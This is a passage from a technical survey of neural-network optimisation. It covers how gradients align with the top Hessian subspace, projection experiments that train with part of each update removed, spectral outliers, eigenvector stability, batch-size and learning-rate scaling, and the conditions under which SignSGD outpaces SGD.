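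Gur-Ari and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion from the alignment that learning seems to happen in the top subspace. To first order, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the loss by $\eta \lVert g \rVert^2$, so if nearly all of the gradient $g$ is in the top subspace, a step confined to that subspace should lower the loss by nearly as much. They did not train a network with confined steps, and warned that doing so might change the subspace itself.

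### Training with part of each update removed

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, experimented with three networks on small datasets: a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a transformer that classifies the sentiment of 1,000 sentences. They trained each network normally until the top subspace contained a running average of 95% of the gradient's length, or about 90% of its squared length. From then on, they kept only the part of each update inside the top subspace (dominant-only training) or only the part outside it (bulk-only training).

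Dominant-only training stopped making progress, and over a long run the loss slowly rose. Bulk-only training lowered the loss as effectively as ordinary training, although it discarded most of each update. At the switch, the convolutional network classified about 53% of its training images correctly and the transformer 69% of its sentences, so both could still improve substantially. The results also held with cross-entropy loss instead of squared error.

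Later studies found the same pattern. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), training again stopped making progress when updates were restricted to the dominant directions, and it followed the ordinary loss curve when they were restricted to the bulk. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) extended the test to local SGD, in which several workers update their own copies of a model and periodically average them. Keeping only the dominant part of the averaged update made the loss stall or diverge, while training with only the bulk part closely matched the standard run and was sometimes slightly faster.

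The dominant part still matters for stability. Song and colleagues found that the largest Hessian eigenvalue grew faster under bulk-only training than under ordinary training, and fell under dominant-only training. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, bulk-only training from the first step often diverged at larger learning rates, although the runs that did not diverge often matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary training. *BSFA* (2025) rescaled the two parts instead of removing either one. Rescaling the bulk part changed the speed of training markedly. Rescaling the dominant part hardly affected the speed, but shrinking it made training smoother.

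These experiments rule out one small subspace as the place where learning happens, but they do not show that learning is spread evenly over the other directions. For ten classes, Papyan's decomposition allows up to 80 smaller outliers beyond the top ten, and Song and colleagues count all of these as bulk. Their results are consistent with progress that depends on only a few hundred directions.

Some studies use the word "bulk" differently. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) examined how small changes to a network's initial weights affect its final weights. It uses "bulk" for the directions in which training leaves such changes almost unaltered. Training confined to these directions made no progress, while training confined to either of two other subspaces, of about 750 and 1,000 dimensions, hardly increased the final test loss. This does not contradict Song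 and colleagues, who use "bulk" for every direction outside the top Hessian eigenvectors.

### Why a large gradient can bring no progress

Song and colleagues traced the alignment to minibatch noise. When they switched from minibatches to the full dataset at a small learning rate, the share of the gradient in the dominant directions quickly fell to almost zero, and it returned to nearly 1 when they switched back. The two methods still followed almost the same path through weight space.

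They reproduced this behaviour with only two parameters. The loss is

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac12\left(1000x^2 + y^2\right),$$

a valley with steep walls in the $x$ direction and a floor that slopes gently in the $y$ direction. The two training examples have losses $L + 100xy$ and $L - 100xy$. Each step uses one of them at random, with a learning rate of 0.0001, so $x$ becomes $0.9x$ plus or minus $0.01y$. The random term keeps pushing $x$ away from zero, and $x$ settles into fluctuations with a standard deviation of about $0.023|y|$. The full gradient is $(1000x, y)$, so its $x$ component is typically 23 times its $y$ component. More than 99% of its squared length lies in a direction that brings no lasting progress.

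The first-order estimate fails here because noise cancels the predicted decrease. When $y = 1$, the estimate predicts that movement along $x$ will lower the loss by an average of 0.0526 per step. The second-order term depends on the size of the individual minibatch gradients, which are much larger than their average, and it raises the loss by the same amount. Movement along $y$ lowers the loss by only 0.0001 per step, but almost nothing cancels this decrease.

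*Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) analyses this effect for general quadratic losses, and derives separate limits on the learning rate for dominant-only and bulk-only steps. Suppose that $g_S$ is the part of the gradient in a subspace spanned by Hessian eigenvectors, $H_S$ is the Hessian restricted to that subspace, and $\Sigma_S$ is the covariance of the minibatch noise there. Expanding the loss to second order shows that a projected step lowers the expected loss only if

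$$\eta < \frac{2\lVert g_S\rVert^2}{g_S^\top H_S\, g_S + \operatorname{tr}(H_S \Sigma_S)} .$$

In the two-parameter example, after averaging over the fluctuations in $x$, this limit is 0.0001 for the steep direction and about 0.32 for the shallow one. The steep direction's limit equals the learning rate in use because the fluctuations grow or shrink until gains and losses balance.

The example also shows how an outlier in the gradient covariance can mislead. When $y = 1$, the minibatch noise has a variance of 10,000 along $x$ and about 5 along $y$. The top eigenvector therefore lies almost along $x$, where the gradients of the two examples differ most, but the average loss falls along $y$.

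Alignment can also arise without noise. At larger learning rates, full-batch gradient descent often reaches the edge of stability, where the largest Hessian eigenvalue hovers near the stability limit of $2/\eta$. The weights then oscillate back and forth across the valley, and the gradient again points mostly along the top eigenvectors. Song and colleagues repeated their projections in this state and again found that only the bulk part lowered the loss.

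Momentum with a coefficient of 0.9 makes a constant gradient component up to ten times as strong, while oscillating components, which alternate in sign, mostly cancel. For the transformer, Song and colleagues measured the effective learning rate, which is how far each update moved along the gradient relative to the gradient's size. Adding momentum to full-batch gradient descent raised this rate from 0.01 to 0.083 in the bulk but lowered it from 0.01 to 0.007 in the top subspace. The imbalance was far larger for Adam with momentum, at 2.7 in the bulk and 0.0004 in the top subspace. Methods with a higher bulk rate trained faster. Under momentum and Adam, the updates no longer aligned closely with the top subspace, but training only within that subspace still failed.

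Other loss surfaces would give the opposite result. Gur-Ari and colleagues analysed a classifier without hidden layers whose data consist of two tight clusters. In the limit where each cluster shrinks to a point, the Hessian has only two non-zero eigenvalues, and the loss is constant in every other direction. The gradient always lies in the top subspace, so dominant-only training would be identical to ordinary training and bulk-only training would do nothing. Training can therefore progress without the outlier directions only if the loss also slopes downwards in the shallow directions, as the projection experiments indicate it does in real networks.

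### Two problems where the alignment is provable

Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2023) proved a related alignment result for the weights rather than the gradient in *Spectral Alignment of Stochastic Gradient Descent for High-Dimensional Classification Tasks*. Their first problem has $k$ classes of $d$-dimensional inputs. The class means are linearly independent vectors of length 1, and each input is its class mean plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $v$ in every coordinate. A softmax classifier without hidden layers learns from a fresh example at each step, with a learning rate $\delta$ of order $1/d$ and a penalty on large weights.

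The theorem compares the weight vector $w_c$ for class $c$ with the matching block of the Hessian or of the gradient second moment, both computed on test data. Let $P_c$ be the projection onto the top $k$ eigenvectors of either block. If $v$ is small enough and the number of test examples is at least a constant times $d$, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$, after a number of steps proportional to $1/\delta$,

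$$\frac{\lVert P_c w_c \rVert}{\lVert w_c \rVert} \ge 1 - O(\varepsilon + v),$$

with a probability that approaches 1 as $d$ grows. The bound then holds up to any fixed multiple of $1/\delta$ steps. The reason is that the weights and the leading eigenvectors all end up close to the span of the class means. In one simulation, with ten classes, $d = 1000$ and $v = 0.1$, the noise in each input was about ten times as long as the class mean, but the alignment still rose quickly to nearly 1.

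In the second problem, the inputs form four clusters, with means $\mu$, $-\mu$, $\nu$ and $-\nu$, where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are perpendicular. The clusters at $\pm\mu$ belong to one class and those at $\pm\nu$ to the other, so no flat boundary can separate the classes and the network needs a hidden layer. Ben Arous and colleagues used one layer of ReLU units and proved that the alignment holds separately in each layer. The incoming weights of every hidden unit align with the top two eigenvectors of the corresponding block, and the output weights align with the top four eigenvectors of their own block. The error is now of order $\varepsilon + \sqrt v$.

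In a wide network, the output-layer block of the gradient second moment initially resembles a sample covariance matrix of pure noise, except for one outlier that arises because ReLU outputs are never negative. As the hidden units learn the cluster means, four outliers separate from the bulk. Ben Arous and colleagues describe this as a BBP transition during training.

Training sometimes produces a poor classifier that recognises only some of the four clusters. The probability of this falls exponentially as the hidden layer widens, but it does not vanish as $d$ grows. Fewer outliers then appear, and the output weights still align with them, so alignment does not show that training has succeeded. The number of outliers indicates how many clusters the network has learned to distinguish, and Ben Arous and colleagues suggest that it could help to decide when to stop training.

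These theorems are consistent with the projection experiments. In both problems, the cluster means are the only structure in the data, so the directions of high curvature are also the informative ones. Real images contain many weaker patterns, which can make the loss decrease along directions of low curvature.

### Layer gradients when the data are uneven

An outlier can also appear among the singular values of a layer's gradient matrix. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) studies the first-layer gradient of a network with one hidden layer. The inputs have one unusually strong direction $u$ and a bulk whose $k$-th largest variance is $k^{-\alpha}$, so the data need not resemble white noise. The numbers of examples, input dimensions and hidden units grow in proportion to one another.

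Two directions in the input space compete to dominate this gradient. One is $X_B^\top r$, the sum of the inputs without their strong component, weighted by the residuals $r$. The other is $u$ itself. For smooth activation functions, and under further conditions on the weights and the data, the outcome depends on how the variance along $u$ compares with the number of examples $n$:

| Variance along $u$ | Approximate rank of the gradient | Main input directions |
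|---|---|---|
| Below $\sqrt n$ | 1 | Usually $X_B^\top r$, but $u$ if the residuals correlate strongly with it |
| Between $\sqrt n$ and $n$ | 2 | Both |
| Above $n$ | 1 | $u$ |

Their simulations use 750 examples, which puts the boundaries at variances of about 27 and 750. ReLU makes the residual direction weaker relative to $u$. Earlier theory for a very strong direction assumed that the labels depend on it, but Sonthalia and colleagues don't need this assumption. A large singular value in a layer's gradient may therefore reflect the most variable feature of the inputs, such as the overall brightness of photographs, rather than the feature most useful for the task.

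Low rank is also a weaker property than confinement to the top subspace. A rank-one change to a 768-by-768 weight matrix can point along any pair of input and output directions, so it has 1,535 free parameters. Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models*, show that in several image classifiers, training substantially changes only a few singular values of a late layer. Such changes can still lie mostly outside the span of the top ten Hessian eigenvectors. Balzano and colleagues also note that theory explaining how this low-rank structure emerges is almost entirely limited to networks without nonlinear activation functions.

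### An update that crosses the BBP threshold

Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, solved a model in which one can calculate exactly when a learned direction becomes an outlier. The network is a single weight matrix $W$, trained to copy a rank-one matrix $W^*$ whose only non-zero singular value is 1. The inputs are white noise and the dataset is unlimited. Each step of gradient descent moves $W$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards $W^*$, so after $t$ steps

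$$W_t = m\,W_0 + (1-m)\,W^*, \qquad m = (1-\eta)^t .$$

The initial weights $W_0$ are random, and the spectrum of $W_0W_0^\top$ follows the Marchenko-Pastur law with variance $\sigma^2$ and aspect ratio $q$. Training shrinks this bulk while the signal grows. By the BBP condition, an outlier appears once

$$\frac{1-m}{m} > \sigma q^{1/4} .$$

A single step produces an outlier if the learning rate $\eta$ exceeds $a/(1+a)$, where $a = \sigma q^{1/4}$. For a square matrix with $\sigma = 1$, this threshold is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.01, the outlier for the same matrix appears after about 69 steps, when $m$ falls to one half.

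The loss is proportional to $m^2$, so by then it has already fallen by 75%. Most of this fall comes from shrinking the random initial weights, but the network has also learned half of the signal. In this case, the outlier appears in the spectrum only after substantial learning.

Park and colleagues found similar transitions in simulations of nonlinear networks and in deep networks trained on real data. However, their outliers are in the weights, and the exactly solved case has no minibatch noise. That case therefore explains how a consistent gradient can produce an outlier in the weights, but it does not predict the spectrum of the gradients.

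### Eigenvalue gaps and stable directions

Xie and colleagues used the power-law spectrum to explain why the leading directions of the gradient covariance might stay stable during training. Their argument depends on the eigengaps, the distances between neighbouring eigenvalues. If the $k$-th eigenvalue is $\lambda_k = \lambda_1 k^{-s}$, the gap below it is

$$\delta_k = \lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_1\left[k^{-s} - (k+1)^{-s}\right].$$

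For large $k$, the gaps between consecutive eigenvalues shrink roughly as $k^{-(s+1)}$, faster than the eigenvalues do. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* tested this prediction on the Hessians of two trained LeNets. Since $s$ was close to 1, the predicted exponent was about 2, and the fitted exponents were about 1.8 and 1.9.

The Davis-Kahan theorem connects these gaps with the stability of eigenvectors. If a perturbation $E$ changes the covariance from $C$ to $C + E$, the angle $\theta_k$ between the old and new $k$-th eigenvectors satisfies

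$$\sin\theta_k \le \frac{2\lVert E\rVert}{\min(\lambda_{k-1}-\lambda_k,\; \lambda_k-\lambda_{k+1})},$$

where $\lVert E\rVert$ is the largest singular value of $E$. In a power-law spectrum, the gap below an eigenvalue is always smaller than the gap above it, so the denominator is $\delta_k$. With $s = 1.3$, a typical value for the LeNet gradients, $\delta_1$ is $0.594\lambda_1$ and $\delta_{100}$ is $0.0000323\lambda_1$. The bound for the 100th eigenvector is therefore about 18,400 times as large as for the first. (A simpler formula in the paper, which assumes that $s$ is close to 1, gives a factor of about 8,300.)

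If the perturbation is 1% as large as the top eigenvalue, the theorem guarantees that the first eigenvector rotates by less than 2 degrees. From the sixth eigenvector on, the bound on the sine of the rotation angle exceeds 1, so it does not limit how far those eigenvectors rotate.

A bound this loose permits instability but does not show that it occurs. If every entry of the covariance grew by 1%, the bound for the 100th eigenvector would be about 620, but none of the eigenvectors would move. *The Spectral Neuron* (2026) notes that the eigenvectors of some matrices do rotate nearly as much as the theorem allows, so no general bound can avoid the dependence on the gap. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) derives tighter bounds for more specific cases, and these remain useful with smaller gaps, particularly for low-rank matrices. Only tracking the eigenvectors through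 training can show how much they move. Gur-Ari and colleagues tracked those of the Hessian and saw the second group of ten change rapidly, which fits the argument.

The power law explains less well why the top subspace as a whole stays stable. Eigenvectors can rotate among themselves without changing the subspace they span, so its stability depends on the eigenvalue gap at its boundary. In a smooth power law with $s = 1.3$, the gap between the ninth and tenth eigenvalues is only 0.7% of the top eigenvalue. Xie and colleagues found a tenfold drop there in some gradient spectra, which makes the gap about seven times as wide for the same ninth eigenvalue. Gur-Ari and colleagues found that the stability of the top Hessian subspace began to decline once it included more than nine directions, one fewer than the number of classes. The outliers' departure from the power law therefore probably contributes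 more to this subspace's stability than the power law itself.

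## What the spectrum implies for step size, batch size and speed of training

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian limits how large a training step can be, while the small eigenvalues determine how fast training progresses in its final phase, and so how long it takes. How much a larger batch helps depends on the gradient noise.

### A quadratic loss

Near a minimum $\theta^*$, the loss is approximately $\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H(\theta-\theta^*)$ plus a constant, where $H$ is the Hessian. As in the analysis by Karakida and colleagues at initialisation, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error along the $k$-th eigenvector by $1-\eta\lambda_k$, so the learning rate $\eta$ must stay below $2/\lambda_{\max}$ for the error to shrink in every direction. After $n$ steps, the error is $(1-\eta\lambda_k)^n$ times its initial value, so with $\eta = 1/\lambda_{\max}$, substantially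 reducing the error in the flattest direction takes about $\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$ steps.

Minibatch noise keeps the error from reaching zero. If the gradient covariance has variance $c_k$ along the $k$-th eigenvector of $H$, each step adds $\eta^2 c_k/B$ to the squared error, which settles where this gain balances the shrinkage:

$$\mathbb{E}[e_k^2] = \frac{\eta\, c_k}{B\lambda_k(2-\eta\lambda_k)} .$$

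Multiplying by $\lambda_k/2$ and summing over directions gives an extra loss of about $\eta \operatorname{tr}C/(4B)$ for small steps, where the trace covers only directions with positive curvature. This noise floor depends on the total gradient variance in those directions but not on how it is divided among them, so white noise and power-law noise with the same total give the same floor.

### Batch size and the largest eigenvalue

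The limit of $2/\lambda_{\max}$ assumes that every step uses the same Hessian, but each minibatch has its own. *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* (Granziol, Zohren and Roberts, 2020) models the minibatch Hessian as the full Hessian plus a random noise matrix. If the entries of the per-example Hessians have variance $\sigma^2$, the entries of the noise matrix have variance $\sigma^2/b$, where $b = B/(1-B/N)$ is close to $B$ for small batches.

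In their main model, the noise matrix follows the semicircle law and the full Hessian has low rank. The semicircle law holds here if the noise entries depend on each other only weakly and every row has nearly the same average variance. If $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian, the largest eigenvalue of the minibatch Hessian is then

$$\lambda_1' = \begin{cases} \lambda_1 + \dfrac{p\,\sigma^2}{b\,\lambda_1} & \text{if } \lambda_1 > \sigma\sqrt{p/b}, \\[6pt] 2\sigma\sqrt{p/b} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

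The upper line gives the position of an outlier, and the lower line gives the edge of the noise. Granziol and colleagues used the upper line to explain the common rule that the learning rate in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can grow in proportion to the batch size. They argued that the rule holds for small batches because the noise term dominates and falls as $1/B$. Once $\lambda_1$ dominates, larger batches no longer allow larger steps.

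However, noise can at most double the outlier, because an outlier exists only if $\lambda_1 > \sigma\sqrt{p/b}$, which makes the noise term in this formula smaller than $\lambda_1$. For smaller batches, the lower line applies, and the learning-rate limit grows only as $\sqrt B$.

Their second model, for the Gauss-Newton matrix, does support the linear rule. Its noise follows the Marchenko-Pastur law with aspect ratio $p/b$, so the upper edge is $\sigma^2(1+\sqrt{p/b})^2$. The paper gives $2\sigma^2(1+p/b)$, which is correct only when $p = b$. When there are far more parameters than examples, the edge is close to $\sigma^2 p/b$, so the learning-rate limit is proportional to $b$ as long as noise dominates.

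Adam follows a different rule, under which the learning rate can grow as $\sqrt B$ if the semicircle law holds. Granziol and colleagues treat the number by which Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient as an estimate of curvature. They argue that this estimate is good in the few outlier directions but much too low in some of the many directions at the edge of the bulk. The constant Adam adds to the divisor, usually $10^{-8}$, is too small to prevent very large steps in those directions. The edge of the bulk therefore limits the learning rate, and under the semicircle law this edge falls as $1/\sqrt B$.

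The two rules thus require different noise models. If the noise followed the Marchenko-Pastur law with $p$ much larger than $B$, the argument for Adam would give a linear rule instead. The argument also assumes that Adam's worst underestimates of curvature do not change with batch size.

Granziol and colleagues tested the eigenvalue formulas on the VGG-16 image classifier, trained on CIFAR-100. With batches of 128, the largest eigenvalues were well above those of the full dataset. Both formulas predicted the average to within one standard deviation, and the one based on the Marchenko-Pastur model fitted better. This is a loose test, because the theory allows errors of about 30% at this batch size.

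They then found the largest learning rate at which VGG-16 would train with a batch of 128, and scaled it up and down:

| Optimiser | Learning rate proportional to $B$ | Learning rate proportional to $\sqrt B$ |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | Stable for small batches; slightly worse at 1,024, clearly worse at 2,048, no training at 4,096 | Poor training or divergence as the batch shrank |
| Adam | Divergence once the batch doubled; higher test error for the smallest batches | Nearly the same results down to 16, slight instability at 8 |

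The linear rule for SGD also worked up to a threshold in a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 and on a low-resolution version of ImageNet. The square-root rule failed for SGD at small batch sizes, which means that the learning-rate limit falls faster than $\sqrt B$ as $B$ decreases. This is evidence against the semicircle model when noise dominates.

The linear rule can also be derived without any random-matrix law. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, used a stability condition from earlier work by Lei Wu and others. Suppose that each example's loss is quadratic along the top eigenvector, that all examples share the same minimum, and that their curvatures have mean $\lambda$ and standard deviation $s_h$. If the batch is a small part of the dataset, the squared error shrinks on average when

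$$(1-\eta\lambda)^2 + \frac{\eta^2 s_h^2}{B} < 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \eta < \frac{2}{\lambda + s_h^2/(B\lambda)} .$$

The denominator has the same form as in the outlier formula above, but here the noise term can exceed $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 10$ and $s_h = 100$, the limit is 0.018 for a batch of 10, 0.1 for a batch of 100 and 0.18 for a batch of 1,000, and it never exceeds 0.2, whatever the batch size.

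### How the step size changes the spectrum

Jastrzębski and colleagues argued that the learning rate and batch size also affect the spectrum. Curvature usually rises early in training until it is too high to satisfy the stability condition for the chosen learning rate and batch size. They called this the break-even point. The weights then start to oscillate along the top eigenvector, which drives them away from more sharply curved regions. With a larger learning rate or a smaller batch, this happens at a lower curvature.

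Their model also assumes that the Hessian and the gradient covariance share their top eigenvector and have proportional top eigenvalues. If so, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance should stop growing at the break-even point too. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at two learning rates and recorded the highest value of each quantity during training:

| Highest value during training | $\eta = 0.1$ | $\eta = 0.01$ |
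|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 26.3 | 211 |
| Largest gradient covariance eigenvalue | 0.68 | 3.30 |
| Smallest non-zero covariance eigenvalue divided by the largest | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The stability limit $2/\eta$ is 20 for the first run and 200 for the second, so both Hessian peaks are close to it. The peaks may be slightly above it because the researchers estimated the Hessian from 5% of the training set, and smaller samples give larger top eigenvalues. The ratios in the last row depend on how many minibatch gradients are used in the estimate, so only the difference between the runs is informative. The larger learning rate made the covariance eigenvalues smaller and more equal.

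Training with smaller batches also reduced the gradient variance. The trace of the covariance peaked at 5.56 in a run with batches of 10 and at 10.86 in a run with batches of 100. Jastrzębski and colleagues measured both traces with batches of 128, so the difference comes from the weights each run reached, not from averaging over more or fewer examples.

On CIFAR-10, the peaks came early, when training accuracy was about 60%. The learning rate had the same effects when fine-tuning the language model BERT and when training a DenseNet on ImageNet. Batch normalisation did not replace a large learning rate. The largest covariance eigenvalue reached 12.05 with batch normalisation and a learning rate of 0.001, compared with 3.30 without batch normalisation at a learning rate of 0.01.

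A measured gradient spectrum therefore depends partly on the training settings. Two studies of the same network and dataset can find different eigenvalues because they used different learning rates.

### Convergence under a power law

In large networks, many eigenvalues are so close to zero that training never lasts $\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$ steps. De Sa and colleagues build on a result by Velikanov and Yarotsky that uses the density of small eigenvalues instead of the smallest one. Suppose that a fraction $Q\lambda^\beta$ of the eigenvalues lies below any small value $\lambda$. After many steps, $(1-\eta\lambda)^{2n}$ is close to $e^{-2\eta\lambda n}$, and its average over the spectrum is

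$$\int_0^\infty e^{-2\eta\lambda n}\, Q\beta\lambda^{\beta-1}\, d\lambda = Q\,\Gamma(\beta+1)\,(2\eta n)^{-\beta},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. If the initial error is equally large in every direction, its squared length therefore falls as $n^{-\beta}$. The loss gives less weight to flat directions and falls faster, as $n^{-(\beta+1)}$.

White noise can also produce a power-law learning curve. When there are as many samples as dimensions, the Marchenko-Pastur law has $\beta = 1/2$ and $Q = 2/\pi$, and the fraction of the squared error left after $n$ steps is about $1/\sqrt{2\pi\eta n}$. Such a curve is therefore not evidence against the Marchenko-Pastur law. In $d$ dimensions, convergence becomes exponential only after about $d^{1/\beta}$ steps, or $d^2$ for this spectrum. If samples outnumber dimensions by a fixed factor, the spectrum's lower edge is above zero and convergence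 becomes exponential much sooner.

De Sa and colleagues proved that SGD on randomly drawn single examples gives the same exponent and constant, where $n$ now counts passes through the data. They normalise the length of each example and assume that $\beta$ is below 1 and that the fourth moments satisfy a condition. For white Gaussian data at the standard step size, shuffling the examples once and reusing that order gives a squared error smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$ than drawing them at random.

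They also tested the theory on numerical representations of CIFAR-10 images and Wikipedia text. The fitted exponents were 0.46 and 0.47, and the predicted learning curves closely matched the measured ones. But they had reduced each dataset to 512 examples and 512 random projections. When these two numbers are equal, the generalised Marchenko-Pastur law gives $\beta = 1/2$ for a wide range of true covariances, so the fitted exponents probably reflect this preprocessing more than the data.

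The exponent $\beta$ describes the smallest eigenvalues, whereas the power laws fitted to gradient spectra describe the largest. A numerical example shows the effect of the whole spectrum. Take 1,000 directions with equal initial errors, scale each spectrum so that its largest eigenvalue is 1, and run 100 noise-free steps with $\eta = 0.5$:

| Spectrum of the Hessian | Squared error left | Loss left |
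|---|---|---|
| All eigenvalues equal | $6\times10^{-61}$ | $6\times10^{-61}$ |
| Marchenko-Pastur, $q = 0.2$ | Below $3\times10^{-7}$ | Below $3\times10^{-7}$ |
| Marchenko-Pastur, $q = 1$ | 11% | 0.23% |
| Power law, $\lambda_k = k^{-1.3}$ | 91% | 18% |

With the power-law spectrum, 6% of the loss and 61% of the squared error remain after 1,000 steps. Most of the remaining error is in directions that hardly affect the loss. A larger learning rate can't help much, because the stability limit is only four times as high.

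### When SignSGD is faster

The SignSGD optimiser changes every parameter by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient to set the direction. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that gradient noise can make SignSGD much less sensitive to a power-law spectrum.

Suppose a parameter's average gradient is $x$ and its noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $a/\sqrt B$. If the noise is much larger than $x$, the sign is nearly random, and its average is

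$$\mathbb{E}[\text{sign}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\sqrt B\, x}{a} .$$

On average, SignSGD therefore acts like gradient descent with each coordinate divided by its noise level. (Muon also acts on average like a rescaled gradient step when white noise dominates.) If the noise variance $a^2$ is proportional to the curvature $\lambda$, the error in each direction shrinks at a rate proportional to $\sqrt\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$, which halves the exponent of the power law. In the example above, with the fastest rate unchanged and no noise in the updates, this would reduce the loss left after 100 steps from 18% to about 1.2%.

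The same formula gives a square-root rule for the learning rate without using the semicircle law. Training on $D$ examples takes $D/B$ steps, and average progress per step is proportional to $\eta\sqrt B$, so total progress is proportional to $\eta D/\sqrt B$. To keep total progress constant as $B$ changes, $\eta$ must scale as $\sqrt B$. For SGD, progress per step is proportional to $\eta$ alone, so $\eta$ must scale as $B$, which is the linear rule.

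SignSGD has a cost as well. Its random movements are about equally large in every direction, so the flat directions take longer to lose the effects of past noise. To compare the two optimisers, Wang and colleagues studied a regression problem with $\lambda_k$ proportional to $k^{-s}$ for $s > 1$, where the initial loss in the $k$-th direction is proportional to $k^{-(1+rs)}$. A larger $r$ makes the task easier, because more of the loss lies in directions of high curvature. With the best learning-rate schedule, the loss above its minimum after $D$ examples falls as follows:

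| Task | SGD | SignSGD |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: $r \ge 1-1/s$ | $D^{-rs/(rs+1)}$ | $D^{-rs/(rs+1)}$ |
| Hard: $\tfrac12-1/s \le r < 1-1/s$ | $D^{-r}$ | $D^{-rs/(rs+1)}$ |
| Super-hard: $r < \tfrac12-1/s$ | $D^{-r}$ | $D^{-2r}$ |

For the hard task with $s = 4$ and $r = 0.3$, a hundred times more data reduces the excess loss by a factor of 4 with SGD and 12 with SignSGD. On most easy tasks, SignSGD's advantage is that it can use larger batches without needing more data. With $s = 4$ and $r = 1$, the minimum number of steps grows as $D^{0.8}$ for SGD but only as $D^{0.4}$ for SignSGD.

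The exponents measured in image classifiers are much lower than 4. At $s = 1.3$, a task is hard only if $r$ is below 0.23, and no task is super-hard, so SignSGD would save data on relatively few problems.

Wang and colleagues also trained a language model with about 100 million parameters. They fitted their loss formula to runs with batches of 64 and 128, and it predicted the loss curve well for batches of 256, with both SignSGD and Adam. This does not establish that the noise in a language model follows the curvature, because the formula has seven adjustable parameters and the test concerns the effect of batch size.

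### When noise does not follow the curvature

Many theories of training assume that the gradient covariance $C$ is proportional to the Hessian $H$ near a minimum. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, object that this proportionality cannot be universal. Doubling the loss doubles $H$ but quadruples $C$, so the constant of proportionality would depend on the arbitrary scale of the loss.

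They derived a different relation for fully connected layers. They paired examples of the same class from two minibatches and expressed the difference in each pair's activities as an equivalent change in the weights. To leading order near a minimum, the difference between the two gradients is the per-example Hessian $h_i$ times that change. The covariance is then approximately proportional to the average of $h_i^2$, while $H$ is the average of $h_i$.

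In the eigenvector basis of $H$, Zhang and colleagues fitted $C_{kk} \propto H_{kk}^\gamma$ within each layer and proved that $\gamma$ must be between 1 and 2. It would be 2 if the Hessian $h_i$ were the same for every example, because the average of $h_i^2$ would then be $H^2$. It would be 1 if each $h_i$ had a single non-zero eigenvalue whose size was unrelated to its direction, because the average of $h_i^2$ would then be a multiple of $H$. Networks trained with squared error were close to the second case. With cross-entropy loss, examples with larger curvature also aligned better with the top directions of $H$, which raised $\gamma$ above 1.

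The two matrices also share eigenvectors only approximately. In a convolutional network, the average correlation of the noise between different Hessian eigenvectors was 0.066. It would be zero if the eigenvectors were the same, and it was about 0.2 after a random rotation.

The step-size limit $2/\lambda_{\max}$ involves only the Hessian, so it does not require $C$ to be proportional to $H$. The linear batch-size rule and the noise floor do not require this either, because the rule depends on how much curvature varies between examples and the floor depends on the trace of $C$. The measurements by Jastrzębski and colleagues remain valid, but their explanation is weaker because, in their own experiment, the top eigenvalue of the covariance continued to grow after that of the Hessian had peaked.

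The speed of training is harder to infer from a gradient spectrum. Xie and colleagues found that in trained networks, the spectra of $C$ and $H$ had similar slopes on log-log axes even where their sizes differed greatly. In that case, a covariance exponent of 1.3 would imply a similar exponent for the Hessian. If $\gamma$ were 2 throughout the network, the Hessian's exponent would be only 0.65, and about 8% of the loss in the example would remain after 100 steps, instead of 18%. Convergence would still be far slower than with a Marchenko-Pastur spectrum.

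SignSGD's advantage over SGD depends most directly on the noise. Wang and colleagues ran regression experiments with noise covariance proportional to $H^\gamma$, for $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and SignSGD beat SGD only when $\gamma$ was close to 1. They did not test higher values. By their argument, the error would shrink at a rate proportional to $\lambda^{1-\gamma/2}$ while noise dominates, so a $\gamma$ above 1 would make the rates even more equal across eigenvalues and could increase the advantage.

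A greater problem is that SignSGD rescales individual parameters, while the eigenvectors of a real Hessian usually combine many of them. When Wang and colleagues rotated the features so that the eigenvectors no longer matched single parameters, the advantage shrank even though the noise still followed the curvature.
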